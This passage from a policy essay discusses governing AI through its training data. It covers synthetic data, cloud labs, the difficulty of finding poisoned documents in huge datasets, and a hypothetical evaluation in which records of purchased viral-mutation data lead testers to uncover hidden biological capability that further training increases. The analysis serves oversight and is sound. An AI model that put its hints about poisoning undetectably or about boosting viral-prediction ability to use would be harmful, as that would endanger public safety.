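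Developers can also use AI models to make their own training data. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model that lacks a dangerous ability cannot produce the data that would teach that ability to another model. That may hold for detailed facts, but reinforcement learning can build new skills through trial and error. They acknowledge that a model could generate dangerous material before its developer adds safeguards, as could any model not covered by the rules. In the long run, they expect synthetic data to be a serious threat to their approach, because a developer could make and use it in secret.

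Biology offers some protection here because a model needs experimental data, not invented measurements, to learn how a real virus behaves. That protection may weaken as laboratories automate. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes "cloud labs", where customers pay to run machines remotely and AI can increasingly help with the work. Controls on data would then need to cover the laboratories that produce it.

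The volume of data is another difficulty. If someone has planted 250 poisoned documents in a training set of 87 billion, an auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 0.003 per cent chance of finding even one. Automated filters can examine every document cheaply, but they find only what they were designed to detect, or something similar. An inventory of sources is more practical for a human reviewer, who can notice an unusual dataset by its name and origin without reading all of it.

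### When harmless data makes a dangerous model

The objection that data does not reliably predict ability is harder to answer. *Data-Centric AI Governance* distinguishes between a model that retrieves dangerous information and one that derives it from harmless pieces. For example, a model might work out how to build a toy rocket from a basic physics textbook and a basic chemistry textbook. A filter could remove instructions for a weapon but would have no reason to remove either textbook.

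Data rules work best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that are hard to obtain, such as measurements of rare viruses. They work poorly for hacking, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming. A regulator that relied on data rules alone would therefore approve some dangerous models, as would one that relied on tests alone.

Filtering can also hinder people who defend against the danger. A model trained without attack code will be less useful for repairing a network, and one trained without virology will be less useful for designing vaccines. Hausenloy and colleagues raise the same problem with racist text, which a model may need in its training data to recognise racism. Developers can give vetted users a separate version with the missing knowledge, but they then have to decide who qualifies, and defenders outside large institutions may struggle to prove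 that they do.

### Using a data record to plan tests

Data can help a regulator even when it does not settle what a model can do. *From capability uplift to capability governance* notes that the US National Academies treat the availability of data as a leading indicator of AI capability. An evaluator can likewise treat it as a reason to examine a model more closely.

Suppose a hypothetical company plans to release a model with open weights and sends it to a government agency for testing. The model scores 43 per cent on the agency's standard virology questions and its predecessor scored 42, so nothing seems to have changed. But the company's training record lists 50,000 newly purchased laboratory measurements of how mutations in one family of animal viruses affect which species they can infect. The evaluators use the record to plan four further steps.

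1. They test the subject of the new data. They ask both models to rank mutations that are not in the purchased set, and compare the rankings with laboratory results. The correlation is 0.50 for the new model and 0.10 for its predecessor.

2. They test related subjects. On a similar family of viruses that infects people, the correlations are 0.15 and 0.10, so little of the new skill has carried over so far.

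3. They add what is missing. The record lists no measurements of human viruses, so the evaluators spend $1,000 training each model on those that anyone can download. The new model rises to 0.40 on human viruses that were not in this extra data, and the old one to 0.20.

4. They look for the cause. Because the two models differ in other ways, the evaluators ask the company to train two small models that are identical except for the purchased data, and repeat the comparison.

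The third step produces the most important result. The model as submitted is not much better with human viruses than its predecessor, but it is a much better starting point for anyone who wants to train it further. The agency could advise the company to keep the weights private or to retrain without the animal data. Without the record, the evaluators would have seen only a difference of one percentage point and had no particular reason to choose that family of viruses or that kind of further training.

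Similarly, the teams that retrained Evo 2 knew which data to add and which abilities to measure afterwards, because its developers had disclosed which viruses they left out of the training data.

The method depends on an honest and reasonably complete record. A company could describe the purchase only as "licensed scientific data", which might satisfy a law that requires a high-level summary but would not help the evaluators. An agency could instead ask for the organism, the type of measurement and the number of records in each specialised biological dataset. It could then compare the answers with the vendor's sales records, if the law required vendors to keep them.
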